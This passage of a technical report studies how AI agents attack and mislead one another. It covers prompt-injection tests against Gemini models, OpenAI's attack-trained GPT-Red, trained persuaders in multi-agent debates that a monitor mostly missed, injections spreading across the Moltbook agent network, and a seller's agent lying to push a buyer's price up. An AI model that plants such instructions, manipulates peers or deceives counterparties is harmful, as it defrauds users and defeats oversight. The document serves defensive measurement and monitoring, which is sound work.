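The Gemini results partly support the idea that capability protects agents from attack. Argon resisted every attack by the weakest attacker, and all defenders did worse against Argon than against 3.6 Flash. But copies of Argon successfully attacked it in 34 scenarios. A defender facing repeated attempts has to resist every one, because the attacker needs only one success. Reid and colleagues make a related distinction between capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, and reliability, the ability to succeed consistently. They consider reliability more important in many deployments.

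Resistance also didn't improve steadily from one version to the next. The weakest attacker succeeded 83 times against 3.6 Flash and 21 times against 3.7 Flash, but 3.8 Flash did no better than 3.7.

The last three rows are harder to reconcile with the idea that capability protects an agent. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and they perform well on standard benchmarks. GLM-5.3 scores 54% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive computer security, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 22%. Yet the weakest attacker beat GLM-5.3 in 92 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 24, so skill in offensive security evidently does not guarantee that a model can resist attacks.

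Kurakin and colleagues think skill in computer security correlates with skill at prompt injection, but they compared only five attackers. Although Argon leads on both skills, Kimi K3 scored only 32% on ExploitBench and was still a slightly better attacker than GLM-5.3.

The Gemini models ran without the filters and other external defences that a deployed product would have, so the rates overstate the risk to a Gemini customer. The ranking of defenders may also depend on the attackers, because Kurakin and colleagues developed the attackers' strategies by practising on an older Gemini model.

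The attackers did better when they could learn from earlier successes. When Argon started with no saved strategies and couldn't save any, it beat 3.8 Flash in 65 scenarios within 150 attempts. When it could save each success and reuse it in later scenarios, it beat 3.8 Flash in 95.

### Attack training and weak attackers

Panfilov and colleagues warned that their curve could fail if somebody trained a model specifically to attack. OpenAI trained such a model, GPT-Red, by starting from GPT-5.5 and rewarding it for beating a varied set of defenders, which trained at the same time to resist it. In ten tests of stealing data from a coding agent, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red and ordinary GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept progressing after that. OpenAI had mixed in ordinary training to preserve GPT-Red's other abilities, so a general knowledge test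 would probably not reveal that it is better at attacking.

Training can help defenders just as much. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against that model in a test based on a public prompt-injection contest. On attacks and scenarios held back from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the set, so the 4% figure does not represent its failure rate in unfamiliar situations.

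An older and more extreme case comes from the game of Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays far better than any human. Human amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It did so by steering the game into positions where KataGo misjudged the safety of a large ring of its own stones. Human players later learned to beat KataGo the same way.

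In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for KataGo. They trained it on hand-made examples of the trap, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and replaced its neural network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, even though the weakness had looked easy to repair because Go has fixed rules and its programs can practise without limit. KataGo's exploitability, meaning how much the best possible opponent could gain against it, was high all along, but its superhuman results against ordinary opponents did not reveal this.

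Language models show a similar mismatch between general strength and resistance to attack, although a Go program is a narrow system and its particular weakness is not evidence about them. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft published in 2025, customers' agents chose between businesses' agents, some of which tried to manipulate them. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. Under prompt injection, both GPT-4o, formerly OpenAI's flagship, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B sent all their payments to the malicious business.

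The Decoder reported similar differences in a security test of OpenClaw. The same agent software scored 2 points out of 100 when it ran on Gemini 3 Pro, 4 on Codex 5.1 Max and 39 on Claude Opus 4.5, although all three were leading models of about the same generation. The scores come from one tester and partly reflect how easily the agent revealed its hidden instructions.

### One persuasive agent in a group

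A single agent can mislead a group of agents that check each other's answers. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with debates in which three agents answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds, then took a majority vote. When one of the three had instructions to argue for a wrong answer, the group's accuracy fell by between 10% and almost 40%. Adding agents or rounds made little difference.

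Part of that drop comes from the adversary's own wrong vote. The change between the first and last round measures persuasion better, because the adversary votes wrongly in both. With GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points over the rounds, depending on the subject, and agreement with the adversary rose. With GPT-4o, accuracy changed by less than 10 points in either direction, and agreement with the adversary fell in all four subjects. The stronger model held up better, but the adversary was a general-purpose model with a simple instruction.

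A trained adversary does more damage. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary by having it practise on a model of the other agents, built from records of their past conversations. When it joined a debate with three honest agents, the accuracy of the honest agents' majority vote fell from 69% to 25%. That vote excluded the adversary's own, so persuasion accounts for the whole drop. A language model used to detect manipulation flagged only 13% of these debates, compared with 59% of debates involving the strongest earlier attack.

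Ju and colleagues also used a simpler game, in which three agents exchange messages and try to meet at the same point on a line within ten rounds. The honest agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B and the adversary on Qwen3-4B, an older model with less than half as many parameters. Even without the adversary, the honest agents met in only 46% of games, and the adversary learned to reduce that to 14%.

Retraining the honest agents on records of the attack largely removed the effect. Given what happened with Go, the same retraining may not stop an adversary that trains against the improved agents.

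Agents can mislead each other without any adversary. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate sometimes lowered accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because models gave up correct answers to agree with their peers. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* counted how often three models changed each other's diagnoses of plants from photographs. Grok-4.20 changed Qwen-VL's diagnosis 324 times and its own in only 1.3% of cases, although it was one of the less accurate of the three. A peer that seems capable can also override an agent's correct reasoning, according to research summarised in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026).

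### Moltbook and the spread of a compromise

Attackers have also targeted agents outside the laboratory. In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) collected 19,802 posts over 72 hours in January 2026 from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Of these posts, 506 (2.6%) contained instructions aimed at the agents reading them. One account published about 60 of the 506, nearly all identical, asking readers to upvote the post and follow certain accounts.

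The 506 are attempts, and Riegler and Gautam did not measure how many agents obeyed. Votes are a poor guide to this because, as they acknowledge, voting on Moltbook may be manipulated. Their report rates the overall risk as critical, but the count supports only the narrower finding that an agent reading Moltbook would regularly encounter such instructions.

Later counts are higher. Keane's *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 13,799 injections among 137,014 items, about 10%. He reports a rate of 18.85% for an earlier, smaller collection, but his counts for it imply 8.8%. *No Agent's Land* classified 18.28% of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, a much broader category. These percentages don't establish a trend, because the studies count different things and one busy account can noticeably change the total.

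On a network where agents read each other's posts, a compromise can pass from one agent to another. An agent reads a post with a planted instruction, follows it, and writes a post that repeats the instruction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that a single injection could spread through the whole network this way. None of the Moltbook counts shows that this happened on a large scale.

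Whether an instruction spreads depends on how many agents read each compromised agent's output and what share of them follow the instruction and pass it on. Suppose 20 agents read each post. If 3% pass the instruction on, each compromised agent compromises 0.6 others on average, and the outbreak dies out after reaching two or three agents in total. If 10% do, each compromises two others on average, and the number of newly compromised agents doubles at every step until the instruction runs out of new readers. The network's operator could stop the second outbreak by reducing the number of readers per post below ten, without making any agent more resistant.

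The calculation treats readers as independent, but readers that share a model can all fail for the same reason. Using different models gives some protection. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had found against one model and tried them on eight others, and many did not transfer.

A compromise can also outlast the message that caused it. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* describes how an injection can alter the standing checklist that an OpenClaw agent consults. The agent then treats the altered checklist as its own instructions, and deleting the original post does not repair the checklist. Shared files carry errors in the same way, as when AI Village's agents spent four days looking for a contact list that never existed. A corrupted tool in a registry reaches every agent that installs it, without a chain of messages.

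### What a monitor must track besides general capability

General capability is still worth recording, both for possible attackers and for the agents being protected. If a buyer's agent stays at 0.80 on the exam while the best freely available model rises from 0.60 to 0.80, the attacker's predicted success rate on the median line rises from 8% to 31%. The choice of exam also matters. Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers' success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology than with scores in science and engineering, so a coding benchmark may be a poor guide to persuasion.

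An agent's resistance to attack needs to be measured in its own right, separately for persuasion and planted instructions, and again after every change of model. The result means little without knowing how strong the attacker was and how many attempts it had. According to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks that people wrote for a public contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, but an attacker that adapted to its target succeeded in 34% of scenarios against the strongest Gemini model they tested.

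The number of attempts also matters in live use, and counting them requires population-level monitoring. On the server marketplace, a seller could make 320 attempts by trying one on each of 320 buyers whose agents run on the same model, and each buyer would see only one of them. The seller would get less feedback than the attackers in the experiment, so it would probably need more attempts, which would make the series easier to notice.

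To estimate how far a successful attack could reach, the operator also needs to know which agents read each other's output and which share a model, a tool or a registry. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether one compromised buyer is an isolated case or the first of thousands.

The debates suggest also recording when an agent reverses its position and whose message came just before. The monitor in Ju and colleagues' experiment looked for manipulation and missed most of it. A record of reversals could show that several agents abandoned their first answers after hearing from the same participant, without the monitor having to recognise a bad argument. An honest expert would produce the same pattern, so it is a reason to check the answer but does not prove an attack.

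## Measuring capability gaps and keeping the measurements current

To judge whether one agent is likely to take advantage of another, the operator of the server marketplace needs to know how much their capabilities differ. It can rate agents by their results against each other, look up an index that combines many benchmarks, measure the length of the tasks each agent can finish, or pair every agent with every other and keep the full table of results. These methods measure different things, and their results go out of date within months.

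### Ratings from pairwise results

A rating reduces an agent's record against many opponents to one number. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, agent A's expected score against agent B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

If A leads by 200 points, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. After each game the system changes A's rating by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets the step size. With K at 32, A gains about 8 points for beating B and drops about 24 for losing. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve but fits all the ratings at once to the complete record. This suits language models, since a fixed model does not improve between games.

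Bargaining has no winner, but an agent's share of the joint profit can serve as its score. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations, averaged over both roles, Gemini-3-Pro took 55.7% against GPT-5.2, equivalent to a lead of about 40 Elo points. GPT-5.2 took 53.7% against Qwen3-Max, a lead of about 25. The sum of these leads predicts a 59% share for Gemini-3-Pro against Qwen3-Max, and the actual share was 58.9%, so a single rating per model describes the results among these three models almost exactly.

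The leads do not always add up. Two successive leads of 200 points imply that the first agent scores 91% against the third. If it actually scores 76%, the ratings still rank the agents correctly but exaggerate the gap between the first and the third. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes real-world games in its full title as transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) but not additive.

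### Equal ratings and complete exploitability

Ratings fail completely when the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose agent A can plant an instruction that only B obeys, B can plant one that only C obeys, and C can plant one that only A obeys. An agent that obeys gives up the entire joint profit. The table shows the percentage of that profit that the agent in each row obtains.

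| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

All three agents average 50, so they get equal ratings, and the formula predicts an even split in every deal. But whenever two different agents meet, one of them loses everything. Three harmless agents that always split the profit evenly would get the same ratings.

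Balduzzi and colleagues propose two remedies in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). One of them, a multidimensional Elo rating, gives each agent extra numbers that describe which opponents it does unexpectedly well or badly against. These extra numbers account for all of the results in the table above, and the ordinary ratings for none.

Their other method, Nash averaging, corrects for duplicate agents. If a second copy of C joins the three agents, B's average against the others rises to 67 and A's falls to 33, although no agent has changed. B looks strongest only because the agent it beats is now more common. Nash averaging treats the table as a game in which each player picks an agent, and weights the agents by the most evenly spread equilibrium of that game. The two copies of C then share one agent's weight, and every agent scores 50 again. The plain average is still useful to a marketplace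 operator, because if most sellers actually run C, a buyer with B will do well there, at least until the sellers switch.

According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), real games tend to mix a consistent order with some cycles. An operator can measure the cyclic part by comparing the results the ratings predict with the actual results. In Liang and Xu's three pairings, the difference is less than half a percentage point, but those agents only bargained. Cycles seem more likely when agents attack each other, because an attack can work on one model and fail on the next, as many of GPT-Red's early attacks did.

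Exploitability measures what the ratings miss. Let S(x, w) be the percentage of the joint profit that opponent x obtains from agent w, averaged over both roles, and let X be the set of all possible opponents. Then

exploitability(w) = max S(x, w) − 50, with the maximum taken over every x in X.

C obtains 100 from A, so A's exploitability is 50, the highest possible value. Exploitability is zero for an agent that no opponent can push below an even split.

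In practice, testers can only establish a lower bound on exploitability, because they try a limited set of opponents, and the best result within that set cannot exceed the best result among all possible opponents. Testing a new attacker can raise this bound but never lower it. In Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 4 Argon, for example, more attacks succeeded as the attacker became stronger and got more attempts. An upper bound would have to cover opponents that nobody has built yet. That is easy in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent has only three moves, but infeasible when an opponent can write any message.

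Even the lower bound can be too high by chance. When a tester tries many opponents in a few negotiations each, the most successful one probably had some luck, so the tester should run it again on new negotiations before reporting its result.

### What a cross-play matrix costs

Cross-play fills a table like the one above with measured results. Buying and selling need separate entries because an agent can be good at one and poor at the other. A table for 20 agents has 400 cells, including those for each agent's deals with its own copy. If an agent's share typically varies by 25 percentage points from one negotiation to the next, an estimate accurate to within 5 points requires (1.96 × 25/5)², or about 96, negotiations per cell. The full table therefore requires roughly 38,000 negotiations, about four times as many as Liang and Xu ran for their nine models.

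Keeping the table current takes fewer negotiations than building it. A twenty-first agent adds one row and one column, which together have 41 cells and require about 3,900 negotiations.

The table describes only the agents tested, with the instructions and tools they had at the time. A seller who rewrites an agent's instructions has in effect brought a new agent to the market, even if the model is the same.

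### Indices and time horizons

An index doesn't require the operator to run anything. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Indices of this kind usually assume that a model of ability C scores

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared this way even if they took different tests. The logit gap from the attack experiments, by contrast, needs both models to have taken the same exam.

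The table compares differences on the index, calculated from Epoch's scores of May 2026, with the average bargaining losses in Liang and Xu's experiment.

| Worse / better bargainer | Better bargainer's lead on the index | Average loss (% of joint profit) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini / GPT-5.2 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-Max / Gemini-3-Pro | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.2 / Gemini-3-Pro | −0.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-Max / GPT-5.2 | 8.8 | 3.7 |

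The encouraging pattern in the first two rows does not hold in the others. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro are nearly equal on the index, yet GPT-5.2 lost more to Gemini-3-Pro than Qwen3-Max lost to GPT-5.2 across a gap of almost nine points. Four pairings is a small sample, and the tested versions may not match exactly. Still, an operator relying on the index would have seen no reason to worry about the third pairing.

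An index for one domain can come closer to measuring the relevant ability. Epoch AI built a separate index for computer security from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits. Bargaining would need its own index, built from negotiations.

A time horizon expresses ability as the length of task an agent can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, developed the best-known version. Testers record how long skilled people take over each of a set of tasks, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With task lengths counted in doublings, the curve is

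success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(horizon / task length))).

The slope b determines how much more reliable an agent is on tasks shorter than its horizon. If an agent has a one-hour horizon and b is 0.6, it completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes. A company that reads "one hour" as the length of job it can safely delegate would see about half of its one-hour jobs fail.

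Horizons are easy to understand and show change over time well, but most of the tasks used to measure them involve no counterparty. An agent that can program alone for hours may still reveal its budget to a seller who asks. The estimate also becomes unreliable near the length of the longest tasks, because an agent that completes almost all of them could have a horizon just above that length or far beyond it.

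### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

An attacker who cannot use the best closed model, or who fears that its provider would notice, can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The time an operator has to prepare is therefore the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an equally capable open one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines this lag as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model reached the same index score.

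Epoch AI averaged the daily lag on its general index from January to late May 2026. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short security tasks and also had them attack simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The newest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general index designed to keep one scale over time.

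| Source and test | Open-weight model | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best available each day | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | Several | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
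| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months |

The general indices give the shortest lags, but they probably overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Closed laboratories also have not released some of their strongest models, so the frontier may be further ahead than the indices show.

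AISI treats its result on simulated networks as weaker evidence than its result on short tasks because it has only a few such networks. Taking over one of them requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than any other model. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and AISI could not tell whether the model lacked security skills or the ability to plan over a long attack. A test with a smaller token budget would have ended before this gap appeared.

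The gap also depends on when it is calculated. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, it was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

It is not clear whether the lag is growing. On cyber tasks, AISI found that it had shrunk from 6–10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. On the general index, it had grown slightly from the 3 months Epoch AI measured in October 2025. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Barry's longer lag in October would fit open models failing to match those advances, but it comes from different benchmarks and can't show whether they did.

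Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models' lag could reach nine months. According to the article, export controls and stronger defences against training on other models' outputs are likely to slow Chinese developers. It also cites an index on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. Part of that gap comes from benchmarks the index's publisher had recently added, on which Chinese models do worse.

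The threat from open models can grow even if their lag stays constant. On Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, which is not a dramatic difference. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks for which companies pay closed providers. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but attackers care about what a model can do, which the lag alone doesn't show.

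### Converting months into index points

If the frontier rises by g points a month, a model that is L months behind should score about g × L points lower. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 eight and a half months later, a rise of about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, a model four months behind should score about 4.4 points lower.

Epoch AI measured the gap in points directly and found an average of 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Converting the lag from months to points gives little more than half of that, mainly because Epoch uses a lenient test for whether an open model has caught up. It repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and refits the index, and counts the open model as level with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate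 to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months, which converts to 6.6 points.

Kimi K2.6, the top open model in late May 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025, so by the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least six months behind. But each score is uncertain by several points, so Epoch's more generous rule may treat the two models as equal and measure the lag from a later date.

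The remaining difference probably arises because the conversion assumes a steady rate. The frontier moves in jumps, and a few strong releases can widen the gap in points before the lag in months grows. The conversion also applies only to the index used to calculate the rate, so it cannot turn a seven-month lag in computer security into ECI points.

Points from different editions of an index aren't directly comparable either, because refitting the index with new benchmark results can move every score, including those of models that have not changed. In October 2025, Epoch AI described a gap of around 7 points as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the scores it published in May 2026, the same two models are only 2.7 points apart. A lag in months is safer to compare over time, because under the strict rule it depends only on the order of the models, not the distances between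 them.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the two models in Project Deal, are 6.8 points apart in the May 2026 edition. The best open and closed models were slightly further apart, but the bargaining results above are a reason not to convert points into dollars.

### How an assessment goes out of date

Suppose an operator assessed its market eight months ago, when the strongest agent available to sellers had a four-hour horizon. Suppose also that the relevant ability has since doubled every four months. An ability that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months, which here is 2², or 4, so sellers can now obtain agents with a 16-hour horizon. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, the strongest agent's success rate on an attack that takes a skilled person eight hours has risen from 35% to 65%. If the buyers' agents still have a two-hour horizon, the horizon of the sellers'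 agents has gone from twice to eight times as long as theirs.

Attackers with little money can also now use an open-weight model with a longer horizon than the strongest agent had at the time of the assessment. A model seven months behind the frontier would have a horizon of 16 / 2^(7/4), or about 4.8 hours. Whenever an assessment is older than the lag between open-weight and frontier models, anyone can download a model stronger than any it covered.

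Projections depend heavily on the assumed doubling time, which also goes out of date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unassisted was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, the four-hour horizon would have grown only to eight hours. But AISI later counted the advances of April 2026 among the largest it had seen since it began testing, so the older rate is probably too slow for planning.

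A new model is the most visible reason an assessment becomes outdated, but an agent can also change while its model stays the same. A new tool gives the agent new ways to act and gives attackers another place to put text that the agent will read. A change to the agent's harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, can alter how long it works on a task or what it remembers.

Tests become less useful as models improve. On Epoch's furniture test, the top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If the odds of a correct answer kept improving at the same pace, the score would reach about 98% after another ten months, and the test could no longer tell the best models apart. An operator that kept using it would see the measured capability gap close even if the real gap had not.

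### Detecting a changed model

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. It may store the model's weights at lower precision to save money, train it further, or substitute a cheaper model, possibly without telling customers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) look for such changes with a standard statistical test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt in a set from both the provider and a trusted reference, then compares them.

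Their test counts how many positions in two answers hold the same token, and combines the averages:

difference = agreement within reference + agreement within provider − 2 × agreement between them.

Suppose that two ten-token answers from the reference agree in 8 positions on average, and so do two answers from the provider. If both run the same model, an answer from the reference and one from the provider will also agree in about 8 positions, and the difference is 8 + 8 − 2 × 8 = 0. If those two answers agree in only 5 positions, the difference is 8 + 8 − 2 × 5 = 6. To test whether a difference of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the labels "reference" and "provider" many times and recalculates the difference each time. If the real difference exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the model has changed, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

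With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical change 77.4% of the time. When Gao and colleagues applied it to commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 differed from the weights Meta had released. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would account for only one or two. Such differences also affect measurements of the open-weight lag, because a tester who uses a degraded service underestimates the model, while an attacker who runs the original weights gets its full ability.

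*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the test much less reliable. For smaller models running at lower precision, it caught the change less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. It did equally poorly when a provider substituted another model in only a fifth of its answers, because replacing a share q of the answers reduces the difference to q² of its full size. At one fifth, the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the change. Running the same model on different software could also produce false results.

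*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses partial substitution. As *DiFR* (2025) describes the method, the auditor gets one answer per prompt from the provider and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then ranks the provider's answer using the copy's probabilities. If the models match, the ranks are spread evenly, so too many in one region suggest a change. The method requires a copy of the model whose probabilities the auditor can see, which rules out most closed models.

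An operator can detect changes in a closed model by saving several answers to each test prompt on the day of the assessment and later comparing new answers with them. The test by Gao and colleagues can make this comparison because it requires only samples of the model's answers. The comparison cannot show whether the provider was serving the advertised model at the time of the assessment.

A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces two or three false alarms a year. Requiring two positive results in a row would reduce that to about one in eight years if the tests are independent, but the chance of catching a typical change would drop from 77% with a single test to 60% with a given pair. A positive result also doesn't show whether the change matters. The provider may have improved the model, or updated its software with no effect on bargaining, so the operator still has to repeat the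 tests of ability.

### When to test again

An operator needs to retest its counterparties both on a fixed schedule and in response to events, because a model can change the day after a scheduled test and slow changes may never be announced. If counterparties' ability doubles every d months and the operator accepts growth by a factor of k between tests, it should wait no longer than d × log₂(k) months before testing again. For growth of 50% and a doubling time of four months, the limit is 2.3 months, or about ten weeks, which is shorter than every open-weight lag in the table above.

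Certain events then move the next test to an earlier date. The table gives a possible rule for the server marketplace. An operator would adjust its thresholds to suit the value of the deals.

| Trigger | What the operator repeats |
|---|---|
| Ten weeks since the last full test | All tests, with a new estimate of the doubling time |
| An agent's model changes version, or two equality tests in a row are positive | That agent's row and column in the cross-play matrix, and its resistance to attack |
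| An agent gets a new tool, new instructions, a higher spending limit or a new harness | The scenarios that involve the change |
| A new model scores higher than the strongest opponent in the test set | Cross-play and attack tests with the new model as the opponent |
| An open-weight model catches up with the strongest opponent in the test set | Attack tests with the model's safeguards removed |
| The best agents score above 90% on a test | A harder test, run alongside the old one once so that the scales can be linked |
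| Someone publishes a new attack, or live data raise an alarm | Attack tests on every agent that shares the affected model or tool |

Model costs need not prevent this. At the prices AISI gives, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs with Opus 4.6 would cost about $850, less than the loss on two of the overpriced server deals. Building realistic scenarios and interpreting the results will probably cost more than running the models.

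If an overdue test cannot run at once, the operator can at least correct the old result by multiplying the strongest counterparty's measured horizon by 2^(t/d) and leaving its own agents at their last measured level. The operator then bases spending limits on the wider gap until new results arrive.

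## What can be recorded in deployed systems, and who can record it

Retesting a seller's agent tests its capabilities, but someone has to keep records of real deals to find out how it behaves in them. When a deal involves more than one company, each party holds only some of the records.

### Kinds of record

| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and tool calls | What each agent read and did, and in what order | Why the agent did it |
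| Transaction outcomes | Prices, deliveries, refunds, and differences between buyers | How the agents arrived at a price |
| Agent identity and principal | Who answers for an agent, and which agents have the same owner | Whether the agent did what its principal wanted |
| Versions of models, tools and instructions | What changed before a problem began, and which agents share a component | Whether the change caused the problem |
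| Tool registries | Which tools agents can get, and what new ones do | Whether any agent used them |
| Decoy systems | How attacking agents work | Attacks on targets unlike the decoy |
| Incident reports | Harm that nobody had thought to log | How common the harm is |

An activity log is the most detailed of these. Reid and colleagues recommend that it cover each agent's actions, its messages to other agents, intermediate results and the context it acted on. A log can also include the agent's written reasoning. This often helps explain a decision, but it is not always faithful, because a model can write down one plan and act on another.

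*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes real-time monitoring, in which software checks each action as it happens and can block it without storing anything. This works for clear rules such as a spending limit, but it doesn't help a buyer who learns a month later that a seller's claims were false.

Version records have to cover tools as well as models, because tools can vanish quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of MCP servers on the public internet, found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared between measurements about 72 hours apart. Some may have been offline only briefly, but an investigator who arrives a week after a bad purchase may find nothing to inspect. The agent's operator can guard against this by saving the tool's description, version and reply with each call. The tool's own log may not show whose agent called. Of the servers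 the study tested live, 91.8% had no OAuth, a common method of tying a request to an account, though some may identify callers in another way.

A decoy is a fake target, such as a supplier account with no goods or a file containing a worthless password. Honest customers have no reason to use the password, so anyone who does is probably an attacker, and the operator can record the whole attempt. The operator can also test whether the visitor is an AI agent by planting an instruction that a language model might follow but an ordinary program would ignore. This test will miss agents that resist prompt injection, which may include the most capable ones.

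Incident reports are most useful when they name the agents and versions involved, because other companies can then search their own logs for the same ones. Reid and colleagues find that companies tend to discover incidents internally and not share them, so others have to discover the same failure again. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests reporting systems that both agents and people could use. Such a system would need to identify who owns the agents, or one supplier could flood it with complaints about a rival.

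### Who holds the records of one purchase

In the $9,600 server purchase, the buyer overpaid by $600 after the seller's agent claimed that another customer was waiting. Suppose the buyer's agent runs on an outside provider's model and uses another company's tool to look up prices.

| Party | What it can record | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Its agent's instructions, spending limit, reasoning, tool calls and messages | The supplier's orders, and what other buyers paid |
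| Supplier | Its agent's instructions and messages, its stock and its other orders | The buyer's limit and reasoning |
| Marketplace | Both accounts, the messages and bids, and the prices of similar deals | Either agent's instructions or reasoning |
| Buyer's model provider | The text that entered and left the model, and the exact version | The supplier's orders and its agent's reasoning |
| Price-lookup tool | The agent's request and the tool's reply | What the agent did with the reply |
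| Payment company | Payer, payee, amount and time | The negotiation |

The buyer's log can show that its agent raised its offer right after reading about the other customer. Only the supplier's order records can show whether that customer existed, and only the marketplace can compare the price with what other buyers paid for the same servers. The buyer has grounds for suspicion, but no party in the table can establish exploitation from its own records.

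Some parties may also have chosen not to keep records they could have kept. Chan and colleagues (2024) note that some cloud providers promise business customers not to log what passes through their models, although they may still retain it for a short time (72 hours in Google's case). If the buyer has such an agreement and keeps no log of its own, nobody can later reconstruct why its agent accepted the price.

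### Joining records across companies

The simplest way to connect these records is for every party to include the same purchase number in its entries. Without one, an investigator has to match records by time. If the marketplace handles 50 deals a minute and the companies' clocks can differ by up to 10 seconds in either direction, each of the buyer's entries could belong to any of about 17 deals.

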